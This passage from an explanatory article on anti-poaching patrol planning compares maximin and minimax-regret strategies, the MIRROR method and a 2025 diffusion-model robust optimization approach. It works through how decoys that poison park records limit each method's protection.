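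For example, suppose one patrol can go north or south and the park does not know where the poachers are. The patrol saves ten animals if it finds them in the north, four if it finds them in the south, and none if it goes the wrong way. A maximin planner sends it north 29% of the time, which guarantees the same average number of animals saved wherever the poachers are. A planner who minimises the largest regret sends it north 71% of the time, because more animals would be lost by missing the poachers there.

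Either plan gives some protection against a lie about where the poachers are, as long as the park still considers both places possible. If decoys convince the park that the poachers can only be in the south, the patrol always goes south.

MIRROR would therefore cover poisoning if the true parameters stayed inside the intervals. In the main simulations, each interval for attractiveness could be up to 3 units wide on the logistic scale. If the park centred an interval of that width on a poisoned estimate, it would still contain the true value unless the decoys had changed the odds of an attack by a factor of more than about 4.5. This margin is generous, but the study does not show how to choose the width when someone may have poisoned the record. The 2021 counter-plan against deception derives its interval from the ratio of deceptive to honest attacks, and a park could try something similar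 if it knew that ratio.

In a simulator based on data from Queen Elizabeth park, MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret of the methods compared, and this held in every setting. The simulator's standard value for deterrence was −5, much stronger than the coefficients estimated from the real data, though the two may use different scales for patrol effort. The published tests do not include rangers following MIRROR's plans.

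*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) allows for errors in a whole distribution of behaviour. It uses a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, to produce possible patterns of snares across a park. The planner then prepares for the worst distribution τ that satisfies

$$D_{KL}(\tau \,\|\, p_\theta) \le \rho$$

where $p_\theta$ is the learned distribution, $D_{KL}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far τ departs from it, and ρ is the largest departure allowed. The worst case gives more weight to patterns that would hurt the defender. It cannot include a pattern that the learned model considers impossible, however large ρ is.

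Suppose decoys have led the model to predict a 1% chance of snaring in a valley where the true chance is one in six. The allowed range includes the true chance only if ρ is at least 0.33. If poachers always use the valley, ρ must be at least 4.6. The method therefore protects a park better against poachers who shift the model's predictions slightly than against those who make their real hunting ground look almost safe.

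The paper addresses errors from noisy data, small samples and imperfect training. Its synthetic data also contain what it calls adversarial noise, but this noise follows a fixed rule and is not chosen by an attacker to change the patrols. On synthetic data and on records from Murchison Falls between 2010 and 2021, the paper's method reduced average regret by 62 to 74% and worst regret by 59 to 79%, compared with planning that trusts the diffusion model.

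On the real data, the researchers measured regret against recorded poaching, which leaves out snares rangers missed. They also tuned the planner's caution on held-out records. If those records contained the same decoys as the training data, the model's predictions would look accurate and the tuning would favour too little caution. A park could reduce this risk by tuning the planner on an independent survey that covers areas rangers seldom visit.
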